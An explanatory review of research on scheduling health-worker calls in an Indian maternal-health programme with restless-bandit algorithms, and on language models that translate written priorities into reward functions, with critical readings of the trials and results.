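# Milind Tambe's research on steering public-health resource allocation with language models

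## The call-scheduling problem and what a reward function controls

Milind Tambe is a professor of computer science at Harvard University and directs "AI for Social Good" at Google DeepMind, according to Google Research's *Milind Tambe* page. A Georgia Tech biography credits his team with AI systems used in public health, public safety and wildlife conservation. Since 2020, part of that research has dealt with a maternal-health programme in India, where an algorithm picks the women whom health workers should telephone each week. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a new way to steer that algorithm. A health expert writes in ordinary language whom the programme should favour, and a large language model turns the request into the formula that the algorithm maximises. They tested this only in simulation.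 The scheduling algorithm itself has a much longer record, including three field trials and about three years of routine use, all with one fixed goal.

### ARMMAN's programme

ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit, runs a voice-message service called mMitra for pregnant women and new mothers. A woman who enrols (a "beneficiary") receives a recorded message of one or two minutes every week until her child is a year old, with health advice suited to her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age. About 90% of beneficiaries live below the World Bank's international poverty line. Many lose interest or have trouble getting to a phone. Roughly 22% drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026).

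ARMMAN's remedy is a service call, in which a health worker phones the woman, encourages her to keep listening and sorts out practical problems such as a bad time slot or the wrong language. There are far too few health workers to call everyone. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* that the working system had about 20,000 new beneficiaries a month and 1,000 calls a week. Even if every call went to a different new beneficiary, only about one in five would get one.

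The software's only role is to produce a list of names at the start of each week. A mobile app divides the list among the health workers, who try each number up to three times and decide for themselves what to say on the phone.

### Restless bandits

Tambe's group models the weekly choice as a restless bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit." In the model, a gambler faces many machines and can pull only a few arms at a time. The arms are called restless because each one keeps changing whether or not anyone pulls it. Here each beneficiary is an arm, and a service call is a pull.

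The model has five parts. The beneficiary's state *s* is 1 ("engaged") if she listened to at least one message that week for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The two possible actions are to call her or not to call her. Four transition probabilities give the chance that she will be engaged next week, one for each combination of current state and action. A budget caps the number of calls at *K* a week. The reward function sets how much it counts when a given beneficiary is engaged. ARMMAN's scheduler used the simplest one possible, R(s) = s, which gives one point for each week a woman is engaged and zero otherwise, whoever she is. This is the default reward, and the algorithm is designed to maximise its long-run total, with later weeks discounted slightly by a factor γ.

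Nobody knows the four probabilities for a woman who has just enrolled. For the first field trial, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), Mate, Madaan and colleagues estimated them from the listening records of 4,238 earlier beneficiaries. They sorted those women into 40 clusters by how their engagement rose and fell without calls, pooled the data within each cluster, and trained a model to assign newcomers to a cluster from registration details such as age, education, income and phone ownership. Pooling mattered because so few women had ever received a call that there was very little data on the effect of calling.

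The group first tried a simpler system that predicted who was about to drop out and prioritised calls to those women, but they abandoned it. The number of women at risk can far exceed the number of calls available, and a prediction of risk doesn't show whether a call would help. Maximising only the next week's engagement can also fail. In simulations by Mate and colleagues, a rule that did this performed worse than calling women at random when the population mixed women who resume listening on their own with women who may never return once they stop.

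### The Whittle index

Finding the best possible schedule for thousands of beneficiaries is computationally out of reach, so the group uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. Suppose the planner receives a subsidy λ for each week in which a given woman goes uncalled. With no subsidy, calling her is attractive if it does any good. Raise the subsidy, and at some point the planner no longer cares either way. The smallest subsidy that brings about this indifference is her Whittle index. In symbols, the planner compares

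- calling: R(s) + γ × (expected future value after a call)
- not calling: R(s) + λ + γ × (expected future value without a call)

With only two states, setting the two equal and solving for λ gives

W(s) = γ × [P(engaged next week, if called) − P(engaged next week, if not called)] × [V(engaged) − V(not engaged)]

where V is the long-run value of having her in that state. (V itself depends on the subsidy, so the software finds W by binary search.) The first bracket measures how much a call changes her behaviour. A woman who will listen anyway has a low index, and so does a woman whom no call will win back. The second bracket measures how much her engagement is worth, and only there does the reward function come in.

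The scheduling rule is then short: compute every beneficiary's index, rank them, and call the *K* highest.

Suppose ARMMAN now wants one woman's engagement to count *w* times as much, for some positive *w*. Her index grows by exactly that factor, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Replace R by wR and λ by wλ. Every term in both options grows by the factor w, so two options that were equal stay equal.
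2. The smallest subsidy that produces a tie is therefore w times the old one, and W becomes wW.

Take three beneficiaries and two calls, with invented numbers.

| Beneficiary | Index, default reward | Called? | Index, C's weight tripled | Called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 | yes |
| B | 0.25 | yes | 0.25 | no |
| C | 0.12 | no | 0.36 | yes |

Tripling C's weight moves her from last place to first, and B loses her call. Doubling it would not have changed who gets a call, since C's 0.24 would still be below B's 0.25. The schedule therefore responds to weights in jumps, and where they occur is hard to guess from the formula alone. If a call has no effect on a woman, increasing her weight does not raise her score, because any multiple of zero is zero. A reward function that uses registration data changes the weights of whole groups at once, for instance by giving 3 points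 for an engaged woman who has no phone of her own and 1 point for everyone else.

### Field evidence for the scheduler

Three trials tested the scheduler, each with the default reward. The first began in April 2021 and followed 23,003 beneficiaries for seven weeks. Mate and colleagues split them at random into three groups. In one group, ARMMAN phoned only women who asked for a call back, as was its usual practice. In each of the other two groups, it also made about 225 calls a week, choosing women with the highest Whittle index in one and going in order of enrolment in the other.

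The measure was "cumulative engagement drops", the number of women engaged at the start minus the number engaged in a given week, added up over the weeks. A woman who was listening at the start and then stopped for three weeks adds three to the total. The group without calls had 1,944 such drops. The Whittle group had 622 fewer, a reduction of 32% (p = 0.044, where 0.05 is the customary cut-off for a result that chance would seldom produce). The group called in order of enrolment had only 101 fewer, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.740). That contrast is the best evidence that the choice of whom to call matters, though the direct comparison between the two calling groups, a 28.3% difference, missed the 0.05 cut-off (p = 0.098).

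In the second trial, reported in *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues compared two ways of training the model that predicts transition probabilities. The older, two-stage method makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then computes the indices. Decision-focused learning trains the same model on the quality of the resulting call schedule. The trial enrolled 9,000 beneficiaries in three groups of 3,000. One group received no calls, and the other two each received 300 calls a week for six weeks. Compared with the no-call group, the decision-focused group had 31% fewer engagement drops (p = 0.024). The two-stage group had 10% fewer (p = 0.48), so the method that had succeeded in 2021 was not clearly better than making no calls.

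The winning model predicted less accurately than the two-stage model over the whole population, but its errors were smaller for the women who most deserved a call. Of its weekly picks, 41% matched the list that would have been chosen with hindsight, compared with 22% for the two-stage model.

Standard significance tests assume that one participant's outcome does not depend on another's. Both trials violate that assumption because calls are rationed, so whether a woman gets one depends on everyone else's index. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this case that compares the women the algorithm selected with the women it would have selected in the group without calls. When they reanalysed the 9,000-person trial, its conclusions held.

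Listening to messages is only a means to better health, and the third trial went after the end itself. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, randomised 34,453 beneficiaries in three monthly cohorts to scheduled calls or none, and ARMMAN later surveyed some of them by phone with 23 questions. The three results that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight come from the first two cohorts:

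| Survey item | No calls | Scheduled calls | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

This evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Dasgupta and colleagues call all three results statistically significant, but the iron result misses the 0.05 mark. Most of the other questions showed little or no difference, and with about twenty comparisons, about one would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance alone. They treat the birth-weight question as a test of the mother's knowledge, but the "correct" answer was 2.5 or more (presumably kilograms), so the score depends on how heavy the baby was. Both groups scored 99% on a separate question about whether the mother knew the weight. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant differences in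 the third cohort and attribute this to its higher listening rate even without calls.

The surveyors approached women in the called group only if they had picked up the service call, but they applied no such condition to the comparison group. Women who answer calls from health workers may differ in other ways, so Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups on the Whittle index to limit the problem. The comparison group also received no service calls, so the survey cannot separate the benefit of a call from the benefit of choosing well whom to call.

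ARMMAN put the scheduler into routine use in April 2022 under the name SAHELI, Hindi for "female friend". Verma and colleagues reported in 2026 that more than 350,000 mothers had benefited by the time the project ended in the summer of 2025. That is a large deployment for a method that had rarely been used outside simulations, though well short of the million forecast in the 2022 paper for the end of 2023. At 1,000 calls a week, SAHELI would have generated fewer than 180,000 calls in total, so Verma and colleagues were probably counting the women it ranked, most of whom never got a call through it.

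### A goal that was hard to rewrite

The reward function remained R(s) = s throughout, and ARMMAN's staff were not entirely happy with the results. In interviews for *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), they said the scheduler gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for little schooling, low income and not owning a phone. Women with low scores have other resources to fall back on, but the default reward does not account for this difference.

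Jain and colleagues tried to fix this by writing a better formula by hand and testing it in simulation, using records of 2,127 beneficiaries and 71 calls a week. They gave low-risk women a reward of 0.3 whether engaged or not, and kept the rewards for high-risk women at 0 when not engaged and 1 when engaged. In the index formula above, the second bracket then becomes zero for low-risk women, so their index is also zero and the calls move to the high-risk group as intended. But the ranking within that group stayed the same, and 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of ever being called.

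Their own solution learns the reward from examples. A manager gives an instruction such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3". The software edits ten weeks of past call records to fit, then adjusts each beneficiary's reward to make the scheduler as likely as possible to produce the edited records. In simulation, this left only 7 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call. However, someone has to program each instruction as two rules, one for the women who lose calls and one for those who gain them. The output is also a separate set of numbers for each of 2,127 women, which no health expert will read through.

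Priorities also change. Behari and colleagues point to programmes that enter new regions or whose populations shift, and Jain and colleagues expect managers in different Indian states to have different priorities. With a hand-built reward, the health expert has to go back to a programmer for each such change.

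## Turning a written goal into a reward function

The Decision-Language Model (DLM) uses a large language model, instead of a programmer, to write reward functions. A person supplies one sentence about whom to favour. The language model writes several reward functions from it, software simulates the effect of each, and the language model picks the one that seems to fit best. Behari and colleagues require no other human input, but they expect health experts to review the simulated results before any real use.

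### The prompt

One of their prompts opens with the goal "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." It then lists the registration data that the reward function may use. Each beneficiary has 43 numbered features, and the list describes 36 of them, all yes-or-no: five age bands, four languages, seven levels of education, three kinds of phone owner, six preferred times for calls, three registering organisations and eight income brackets. Behari and colleagues hid the other seven as sensitive. (These probably concern earlier pregnancies, which they say they left out.)

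Coding rules follow. The model must answer with a single line of Python, add a short explanation, and make the reward higher when the woman is engaged. The prompt also contains a solved example, for the goal of favouring women who are both older and richer:

reward = 0.1s + 2s × (aged 51–60 and in the top income bracket)

Here, s is the engagement state, and the part in brackets equals 1 when its condition holds. An engaged week is therefore worth 2.1 points for a woman in the favoured group and 0.1 for anyone else.

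Behari and colleagues wrote a ground-truth reward for each of their 16 test goals, and all 16 have the same form as this example and use the same two numbers, 0.1 and 2. For the goal about the oldest, a model could reproduce the ground truth exactly by copying the example and deleting the income condition. Good results on these goals are therefore better evidence that the model can find the right features than that it can set sensible weights.

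### The loop

Each round then runs through five steps:

1. The language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
2. For each candidate, the software trains a calling policy to maximise it.
3. The software runs the trained policy on simulated beneficiaries and counts the weeks in which each woman is engaged.
4. It turns the counts into a state-feature distribution, written out as text. The share of a group is the engaged weeks of its members divided by the engaged weeks of everyone.
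5. The language model reads the goal, the candidates and their distributions, and names the best candidate (the "reflection" step). The winner goes into the next round's prompt as an attempt to improve on.

For each goal, Behari and colleagues had Google's Gemini Pro write two candidate reward functions in each of two rounds, and they trained a policy on each of the four. They estimated the simulated women's transition probabilities from the records of 7,668 real beneficiaries, and each run drew a sample of 48.

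The second step uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, where ARMMAN's scheduler uses the Whittle index. The software puts a price λ on every call. A neural network learns whether the long-run reward from calling a given woman is worth that price:

value of an action = R(s) − λ × (1 if it is a call, 0 if not) + β × (expected future value)

where β discounts later weeks. The software adjusts λ to keep the calls within the budget. This is Whittle's subsidy in reverse, since charging for a call has the same effect on the choice as paying for not making one.

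### Why the bandit still makes the schedule

Behari and colleagues prefer to keep the restless bandit as the planner rather than use the simpler design of giving the language model a list of women and asking it whom to call. They consider the bandit's allocations more principled. They add that the language model can use simulated results to correct itself, and that people can inspect a reward function written as code.

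The first of these reasons is the strongest. Registration data don't show how much a call would change a particular woman's behaviour, but the bandit uses an estimate of that effect. However badly the language model sets a weight, calling a woman whom a call can't help doesn't increase the reward. The damage from a bad reward function is therefore limited to favouring the wrong people among those who would benefit, though that is still serious.

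A health expert can check a one-line reward function with an age band and two weights, but could hardly check a list of a thousand names every week. The division of labour also keeps individual records out of the prompts, which contain only feature names and group percentages.

### Choosing without a score

The loop adapts an idea from robotics. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots, including a hand that learned to spin a pen. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Each candidate received a numerical score for how well the robot trained on it did the task, and GPT-4 used the highest-scoring one to write the next round. A single search produced 80 candidates, in five rounds of 16, compared with DLM's four.

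DLM has no formula for scoring how well a call schedule serves a goal such as "slightly focus on the oldest", whereas pen spinning can be scored by counting rotations. A programme with such a formula would not need a language model to write a reward function. Behari and colleagues used their ground-truth rewards only for testing, so the language model that writes the candidate reward functions also has to judge them.

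In the pseudocode, Ma and colleagues replace their best reward function only when a new one scores higher, whereas DLM returns the function picked in the last round, even if the first round produced a better one. Behari and colleagues found that, for some goals, further rounds made a good function worse.

Behari and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that a language model can turn a written goal into a reward function. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and assume that the model has already identified the relevant features. The model then has to find the weights, each taken from a grid such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. If it always rates a state-feature distribution more highly as the weights approach the right ones, it can raise one weight at a time until the rating stops improving. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can carry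 out this search, and that the number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of weights times the size of the grid.

The proof shows that such a network could exist, but not that Gemini Pro searches this way, and it relies mostly on the assumption of consistently improving judgement. Even a reward with two weights, each with five possible values, could take about ten trials, more than twice as many as DLM makes.

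### The "oldest" example

Behari and colleagues show one complete round for the goal of favouring the oldest women. The ground-truth reward function, which the model did not see, favours only women aged 51 to 60. The two candidate reward functions and their simulated results were as follows.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | 3s + 4s × (aged 31–60) | 0.1s + 2s × (aged 41–60) |
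| Points per engaged week, favoured group | 7 | 2.1 |
| Points per engaged week, everyone else | 3 | 0.1 |
| Share of engagement, ages 10–20 | 18.18% | 17.42% |
| Ages 21–30 | 27.75% | 26.24% |
| Ages 31–40 | 22.95% | 21.78% |
| Ages 41–50 | 2.95% | 2.90% |
| Ages 51–60 | 28.17% | 31.65% |

The model chose the second, which is sensible given the shares and also has an age range closer to the ground truth. Behari and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection helps the model find the right features.

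The shares may not have determined the model's choice, though. Behari and colleagues say that reflection relies purely on simulated outcomes, but the prompt for this step also shows the model each reward function, and a reader who saw only the two formulas would pick the second as well. Repeating the step without the formulas would show whether the shares alone lead the model to the same choice.

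The word "slightly" also seems to have had little influence. Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the schedule unchanged, so only the ratio between groups matters. The first candidate weights a favoured woman's engagement a little over twice as heavily as anyone else's, and the second weights it 21 times as heavily. On a plain reading of the goal, the first has the better weights but the second has the better age range. The distribution contains no figures for the default reward, so the model can't use it to determine whether 31.65% is a slight increase for the oldest women or a huge one.

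(A band of 51 to 60 is in any case strange for a programme for pregnant women and new mothers. In Behari and colleagues' two other worked examples its share is zero, so these percentages depend heavily on which 48 women the simulation happens to draw.)

Shares also hide changes in the total. Because they always add up to 100%, a reward function could raise the oldest women's share while overall engagement fell, and the text given to the model would look like a success. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) makes a related objection to DLM and similar systems, warning that optimising purely for stated preferences risks distorting the underlying task. *VORTEX* (2025) deals with the problem by keeping a fixed base reward and letting the language model write only an addition to it. After each round, the software compares both the group shares and the result on the original task, and uses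 them to revise the prompt. In the ARMMAN setting, that would show the model how much a preference reduces total engagement.

### PRIORITY2REWARD

In *PRIORITY2REWARD* (AAAI 2025), Verma, Nguyen and colleagues found that DLM's reinforcement learning was too slow to handle more than a few hundred beneficiaries in practice. They wanted health workers to be able to type a preference and see its effect on screen themselves, so they replaced the reinforcement learning with the Whittle index. Their demonstration simulates 12 weeks with 2,100 beneficiaries and 210 calls a week. For each request, Gemini Pro writes four reward functions, and the software simulates each one ten times.

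They also store indices for reuse. If two reward functions differ only for women aged 41 to 50, for example, the software doesn't need to recompute anyone else's index. Together, the two changes made the tool about five times faster.

Every reward function in Behari and colleagues' worked examples is a weight times s, so the software could also save time by computing each woman's index once, under the default reward, and multiplying it by the weight a new function gives her. It would then need to repeat only the simulation for each new function.

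PRIORITY2REWARD also shows people charts of how calls and engagement are distributed across age, income and other groups. The charts include the default reward for comparison, which DLM's text summary lacks, so a health worker can see which groups gain or lose calls from the request, and by how much. This makes PRIORITY2REWARD the better design for a person who has to approve the result, although it too has run only in simulation.

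### DPO-PRO

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid repeated simulation altogether by fine-tuning a small open model, Phi-3 Mini, to write a good reward function on the first attempt. They argue that nonprofits with sensitive data may be unable to use large commercial models, and that smaller models are worse at reflection. DLM's prompts contain no individual records, which weakens the privacy argument. But a nonprofit using an open model also would not have to depend on a company's service and prices.

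Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here, each answer is a reward function, and nobody can judge it well without knowing what schedule it leads to, so many labels will be wrong. DPO-PRO allows for this by training on a pessimistic reading of each label.

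Let *q* be the estimated probability that answer A is better than answer B. DPO-PRO considers every probability *p* close enough to *q*, meaning that (p − q)² ÷ (q(1 − q)) is at most ρ, and uses the one that makes the model's current leaning look worst. The loss is a straight-line function of *p*, so the worst case always lies at the edge of the allowed range:

- if the model currently favours A, p = q − √(ρq(1 − q))
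- if the model currently favours B, p = q + √(ρq(1 − q))

with *p* kept between 0 and 1. Suppose a judge picks A in seven of ten tries, so q = 0.7, and set ρ = 0.1. The square root comes to about 0.145. If the model already favours A, it trains on 0.555, little better than a coin toss, and has hardly any reason to become more confident. If it favours B, it trains on 0.845 and gets a stronger push towards A. When the judge is unanimous, q is 0 or 1 and the adjustment vanishes.

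Kim and colleagues took 190 written goals and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produce 20 reward functions for each. They simulated the results and had the same model choose between two of them ten times, for each of 50 pairs per goal. The spread of the ten answers gives *q*. The weakness is that *q* measures only how consistent the model is, so a mistake it makes all ten times gets full trust.

They tested the result on 2,100 beneficiaries with 210 calls a week. They measured the total reward under the human-written ground truth and the win rate, which is how often GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting schedule to a reference schedule. They also repeated the training with noisier labels, reversing each preference with 30% probability. DLM, which they ran with Gemini 2.0, needs no such training, so it has only one score on each measure.

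| Method | Ground-truth reward | With added noise | Win rate | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |
| Plain DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |

DLM beat DPO-PRO on both measures, and its win rate was seven percentage points above DPO-PRO's best, so Kim and colleagues are generous in calling the two comparable. The ground-truth gap looks small, at 3% to 5% for ρ = 0.3, but it is hard to know how much of the achievable improvement that represents without a score for random calling. DLM also used a large commercial model and DPO-PRO a small open one, so DLM's lead could be due to simulation or to model size.

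DPO-PRO beat plain DPO on the ground-truth measure at every setting. Surprisingly, added noise improved every fine-tuned model on that measure. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already poor and that extra noise kept the models from fitting quirks in those labels. If so, better labels would probably help more than a better way of discounting bad ones. Their workshop paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that results depend on label quality. In tests with a larger open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons without added noise, against 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With noise, DPO-PRO led by 63.9% to 45.0%.

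In the sample outputs, the more cautious DPO-PRO rewarded fewer features than plain DPO. When asked to favour midday calls to women registered through an NGO, plain DPO rewarded two time slots, 10:30 to 12:30 and 12:30 to 3:00, while DPO-PRO rewarded only the second. When asked to favour the young and the elderly, plain DPO added bonuses for low education and low income, even though the request mentioned neither. DPO-PRO left out the income bonus but kept the education bonus. As printed, the formulas add these bonuses whether or not the woman is engaged. Such bonuses would cancel out of the Whittle index and leave the schedule unchanged, so the printed formulas are presumably abbreviated.

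DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is speed. DLM's running time grows in proportion to the number of beneficiaries, while DPO-PRO's stays the same because it runs no simulations after training. But a health expert who wants to see who gains and who loses still needs a simulation of the final reward function. With Whittle indices, this need not take long. PRIORITY2REWARD simulates 2,100 women for 12 weeks in each of ten runs, a total of 252,000 simulated weeks per candidate, which is a small amount of computation. A programme that plans to check the result anyway therefore saves less time with DPO-PRO than the difference between the two methods' running times.

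### WHIRL

WHIRL, a method Jain and colleagues published in December 2024, learns rewards from edited call records and uses no language model. It can handle goals that depend on recent behaviour, which DLM's list of registration features doesn't cover. In one simulation, the state recorded whether a woman had listened in each of the past three weeks, and the instruction was to move calls towards women who had mostly stopped listening. WHIRL also increased calls to women who had listened in the first two weeks but not the third. The instruction didn't cover these women, but another missed week would have put them in a group that it did cover. An exact instruction leaves less room for misreading than a sentence in ordinary language, but it takes a programmer's time. Moving calls also may not increase listening much. In another test, 25% more calls to women with little schooling raised their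 listening by only 0.4%. Jain and colleagues therefore have the manager compare simulated calls and listening under the old and new rewards, and either approve the change or give a new instruction.

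## Checking that the reward function does what was asked

Behari and colleagues tested DLM on 16 goals by measuring how much ground-truth reward its call schedules earned. On most goals, the schedules came close to the best available. But the published tables and examples suggest that a reward function can score well while favouring the wrong women.

### The 16-goal test

All 16 goals are in English, and each asks the model to favour some women slightly while still prioritising everyone. Ten use one kind of feature, such as age or income. The other six combine two, such as age and language in a goal that favours middle-aged women who speak Marathi.

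Behari and colleagues ran each goal 200 times with different random seeds. For each run, they drew a new sample of 48 women, trained the policies on them, and scored the policies in 50 simulated ten-week trials. Training and scoring used the same women, so the test measures how well DLM translates a goal but doesn't measure how closely the simulated women resemble real ones.

They score each policy by the ground-truth reward it earns, R, on a scale set by two other policies:

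normalized reward = (R − R_random) ÷ (R_truth − R_random)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that random calling earns 200 points, a policy trained on the ground truth earns 260, and DLM earns 254. DLM's score is (254 − 200) ÷ (260 − 200), or 0.9.

The scale has no units, so the score doesn't show how much a schedule helps the women. If the best schedule adds only a few engaged weeks to what random calling achieves, a score of 0.9 means 90% of those few weeks. Random calling is also a weak baseline, since making no calls at all scored only slightly worse, averaging −0.06.

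A score of 1 is not a true ceiling either, because the policy that defines it also comes from imperfect training. An earlier draft of the paper used 11 goals with stronger wording. DLM scored 1.46 on one of them, which means its policy earned more ground-truth reward than the policy trained on the ground truth.

### Results

In the main text, Behari and colleagues report averages of 0.57 for the default reward, 0.87 for DLM without reflection and 0.93 with it. Their appendix gives 0.85 and 0.92 for the two DLM versions, which match the averages of its 16 rows. They don't explain the difference. It might come from using interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of runs, as their main chart does, but that would probably have changed the default's average too, and it is 0.57 in both places. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

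The table below uses the appendix figures. The "gap closed" column, calculated from those figures, shows how far DLM with reflection closed the gap between the default's score and 1. Precision is the share of features in DLM's reward functions that also appear in the ground truth.

| Whom to favour | Default | DLM, no reflection | DLM, with reflection | Gap closed | Precision, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
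| Oldest | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 98% | 0.54 |
| Low income | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.29 |
| Hindi speakers | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 93% | 0.87 |
| Low education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 52% | 0.45 |
| Youngest and oldest | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 83% | 0.84 |
| Middle income | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 66% | 0.54 |
| No phone of her own | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.11 |
| Poor and young | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 97% | 0.38 |
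| Marathi speakers in middle age | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 78% | 0.83 |
| Early and late workers | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 58% | 0.42 |
| Lowest incomes | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 83% | 0.93 |
| Early-morning calls, NGO | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 87% | 0.84 |
| Morning calls, NGO | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 73% | 0.95 |
| Afternoon calls, NGO | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 68% | 0.96 |
| Evening calls, NGO | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 78% | 0.94 |
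| "Technically challenged" | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 78% | 0.06 |

DLM with reflection beat the default on all 16 goals, each time with p below 0.05, and DLM without reflection did so on 11. This is the paper's most solid result, and it supports the basic claim that a written sentence can move the schedule towards a stated goal.

The default is a better baseline than random calling for measuring DLM's improvement, because a programme already gets 0.57 from the default without a language model. Measured from the default, DLM with reflection closed about 81% of the gap on average. Its worst result was on low education, where it closed about half.

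### What reflection added

Reflection significantly improved the score on eight goals, but four scores fell. The largest gain, from 0.67 to 0.90, was for women registered through an NGO who prefer evening calls.

Behari and colleagues used one-sided tests that could only detect whether reflection helped. For the two largest falls in score, the p-values were 0.999 (youngest and oldest) and 0.985 (morning calls). Testing for harm instead would give p-values of about 0.001 and 0.015, so reflection did statistically significant harm on both goals. The researchers describe such cases as rare and of little practical importance, since the scores stay high. The claim about practical importance is reasonable for a fall from 1.00 to 0.92, but two goals in 16 is not especially rare.

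It is also unclear how much of the average gain comes from the model's judgement. With reflection, the model picks an earlier attempt and sees it before writing its second batch, which might help even if the pick was bad. Comparing this with a version that picks at random would separate the two effects.

Behari and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, but it brought no significant improvement. On the low-income goal, the score with reflection was 0.62, compared with 0.97 in the main test. Their sample prompt for DLM already includes a short example of step-by-step reasoning, which may have left little room for improvement.

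### High scores with the wrong features

In Behari and colleagues' table, the precision of the model's reward functions averages 0.62 with reflection and is 0.54 or lower on half the goals, although they write that precision and recall are both consistently high. (Recall is the share of the ground truth's features that a reward function uses.) Some of the low precision figures are fairly harmless. For example, the ground truth for the oldest women uses one age band, so a reward function that also includes the next band down gets 0.5.

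The two lowest figures are harder to dismiss. For women without a phone of their own, precision was 0.11 and recall 0.17, yet the score was 0.97. For the "technically challenged" goal, precision was 0.06 and the score 0.92. For this second goal, the model has to infer which women have technical trouble reaching a phone, and the ground truth defines them as women who use a husband's or family's phone. Behari and colleagues suggest that DLM may have used features that correlate with the intended ones. If women who share a phone also tend to have less schooling, rewarding low schooling reaches many of the same women.

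The low precision and recall for the phone-ownership goal may have a simpler explanation. The data list three possible owners (the woman, her husband or her family), so "not her own phone" and "her husband's or her family's phone" pick out the same women but share no features. If a model used one condition and the ground truth used the other, the model would score zero on both precision and recall but still produce a perfect schedule. If this happened often, the low figures are an artefact of counting features.

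Something similar occurs in a printed reward function for the "technically challenged" goal:

0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone, and registered by an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre)

The list contains only those three registering organisations, so the second condition excludes nobody. The function rewards women who use a husband's phone, which is half of the ground truth, but only one of the function's four features counts as correct.

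Another worked example for the same goal is more worrying. The model had to choose between these two candidates, shown here in simplified form with their simulated results:

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | 0.1s + 2s × (aged 31–50, and husband's or family's phone) | s × (1, plus 5 if aged 10–20, 4 if aged 21–30, 3 if she speaks Gujarati, 2 if family's phone) |
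| Share of engagement, own phone | 34.69% | 33.76% |
| Husband's phone | 31.75% | 32.50% |
| Family's phone | 33.56% | 33.74% |
| Ages 21–30 | 84.35% | 84.78% |
| Ages 31–50 | 10.27% | 10.01% |

The model chose the second candidate. Behari and colleagues regard this as a failure of reflection, since that candidate contains only one of the two relevant features. It mostly rewards youth, giving 6 points for an engaged week to a teenager with her own phone and 3 to a woman of 35 who relies on her family's phone. Judged only by the shares, though, the second candidate is very slightly better, with 66.2% of engagement going to women without their own phone, against 65.3%.

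These two formulas favour quite different women, yet no group's share differs by more than about one percentage point between them. This is probably because the shares include every week in which a woman would have listened anyway, which can hide the effect of the calls. A health expert who read only the shares could not tell the two formulas apart, so she would also need to read the formulas themselves and preferably see who gets called.

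A high score therefore means only that a schedule earned nearly as much ground-truth reward as the best one in the test, for the women in these samples. The formula may still pick out the wrong group. This matters most when a programme enters a new region or its population shifts, which is the situation Behari and colleagues built DLM for, because a substitute feature that matches the right women in one place may not match them in the next.

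### How much is "slightly"?

The ground-truth rewards may also be a poor measure of the goals. All of them weight the favoured group 21 to 1, which few people would call a slight preference. At that ratio, gaining one engaged week among the oldest women would justify losing 20 among everyone else.

The earlier draft may explain the mismatch. Its goals were blunter ("Focus on the most elderly by age distribution"), and many of its ground-truth rewards used a ratio of 101 to 1. The final paper's wording is much milder, but its weights still heavily favour one group.

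DLM's reward functions sometimes matched the wording of the request more closely than the ground truth did. In one printed example for the oldest women, the function without reflection was 0.6s + 0.4s × (oldest), which gives the oldest women about 1.7 times the weight of the others. With reflection it was s + 0.2s × (oldest), which gives them 1.2 times the weight. Behari and colleagues present this as reflection refining the weights, but the change moved the weights further from the ground truth and closer to the request's word "slightly". The average score on this goal still rose from 0.91 to 0.99.

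That average covers 200 runs, many of which presumably used other weights. But if weights of 1.2 to 1 can get a nearly perfect score when the ground truth is 21 to 1, the test is a weak check on the weights. This can happen because the schedule changes in jumps, and a small bonus may be enough to lift a woman over the cut-off.

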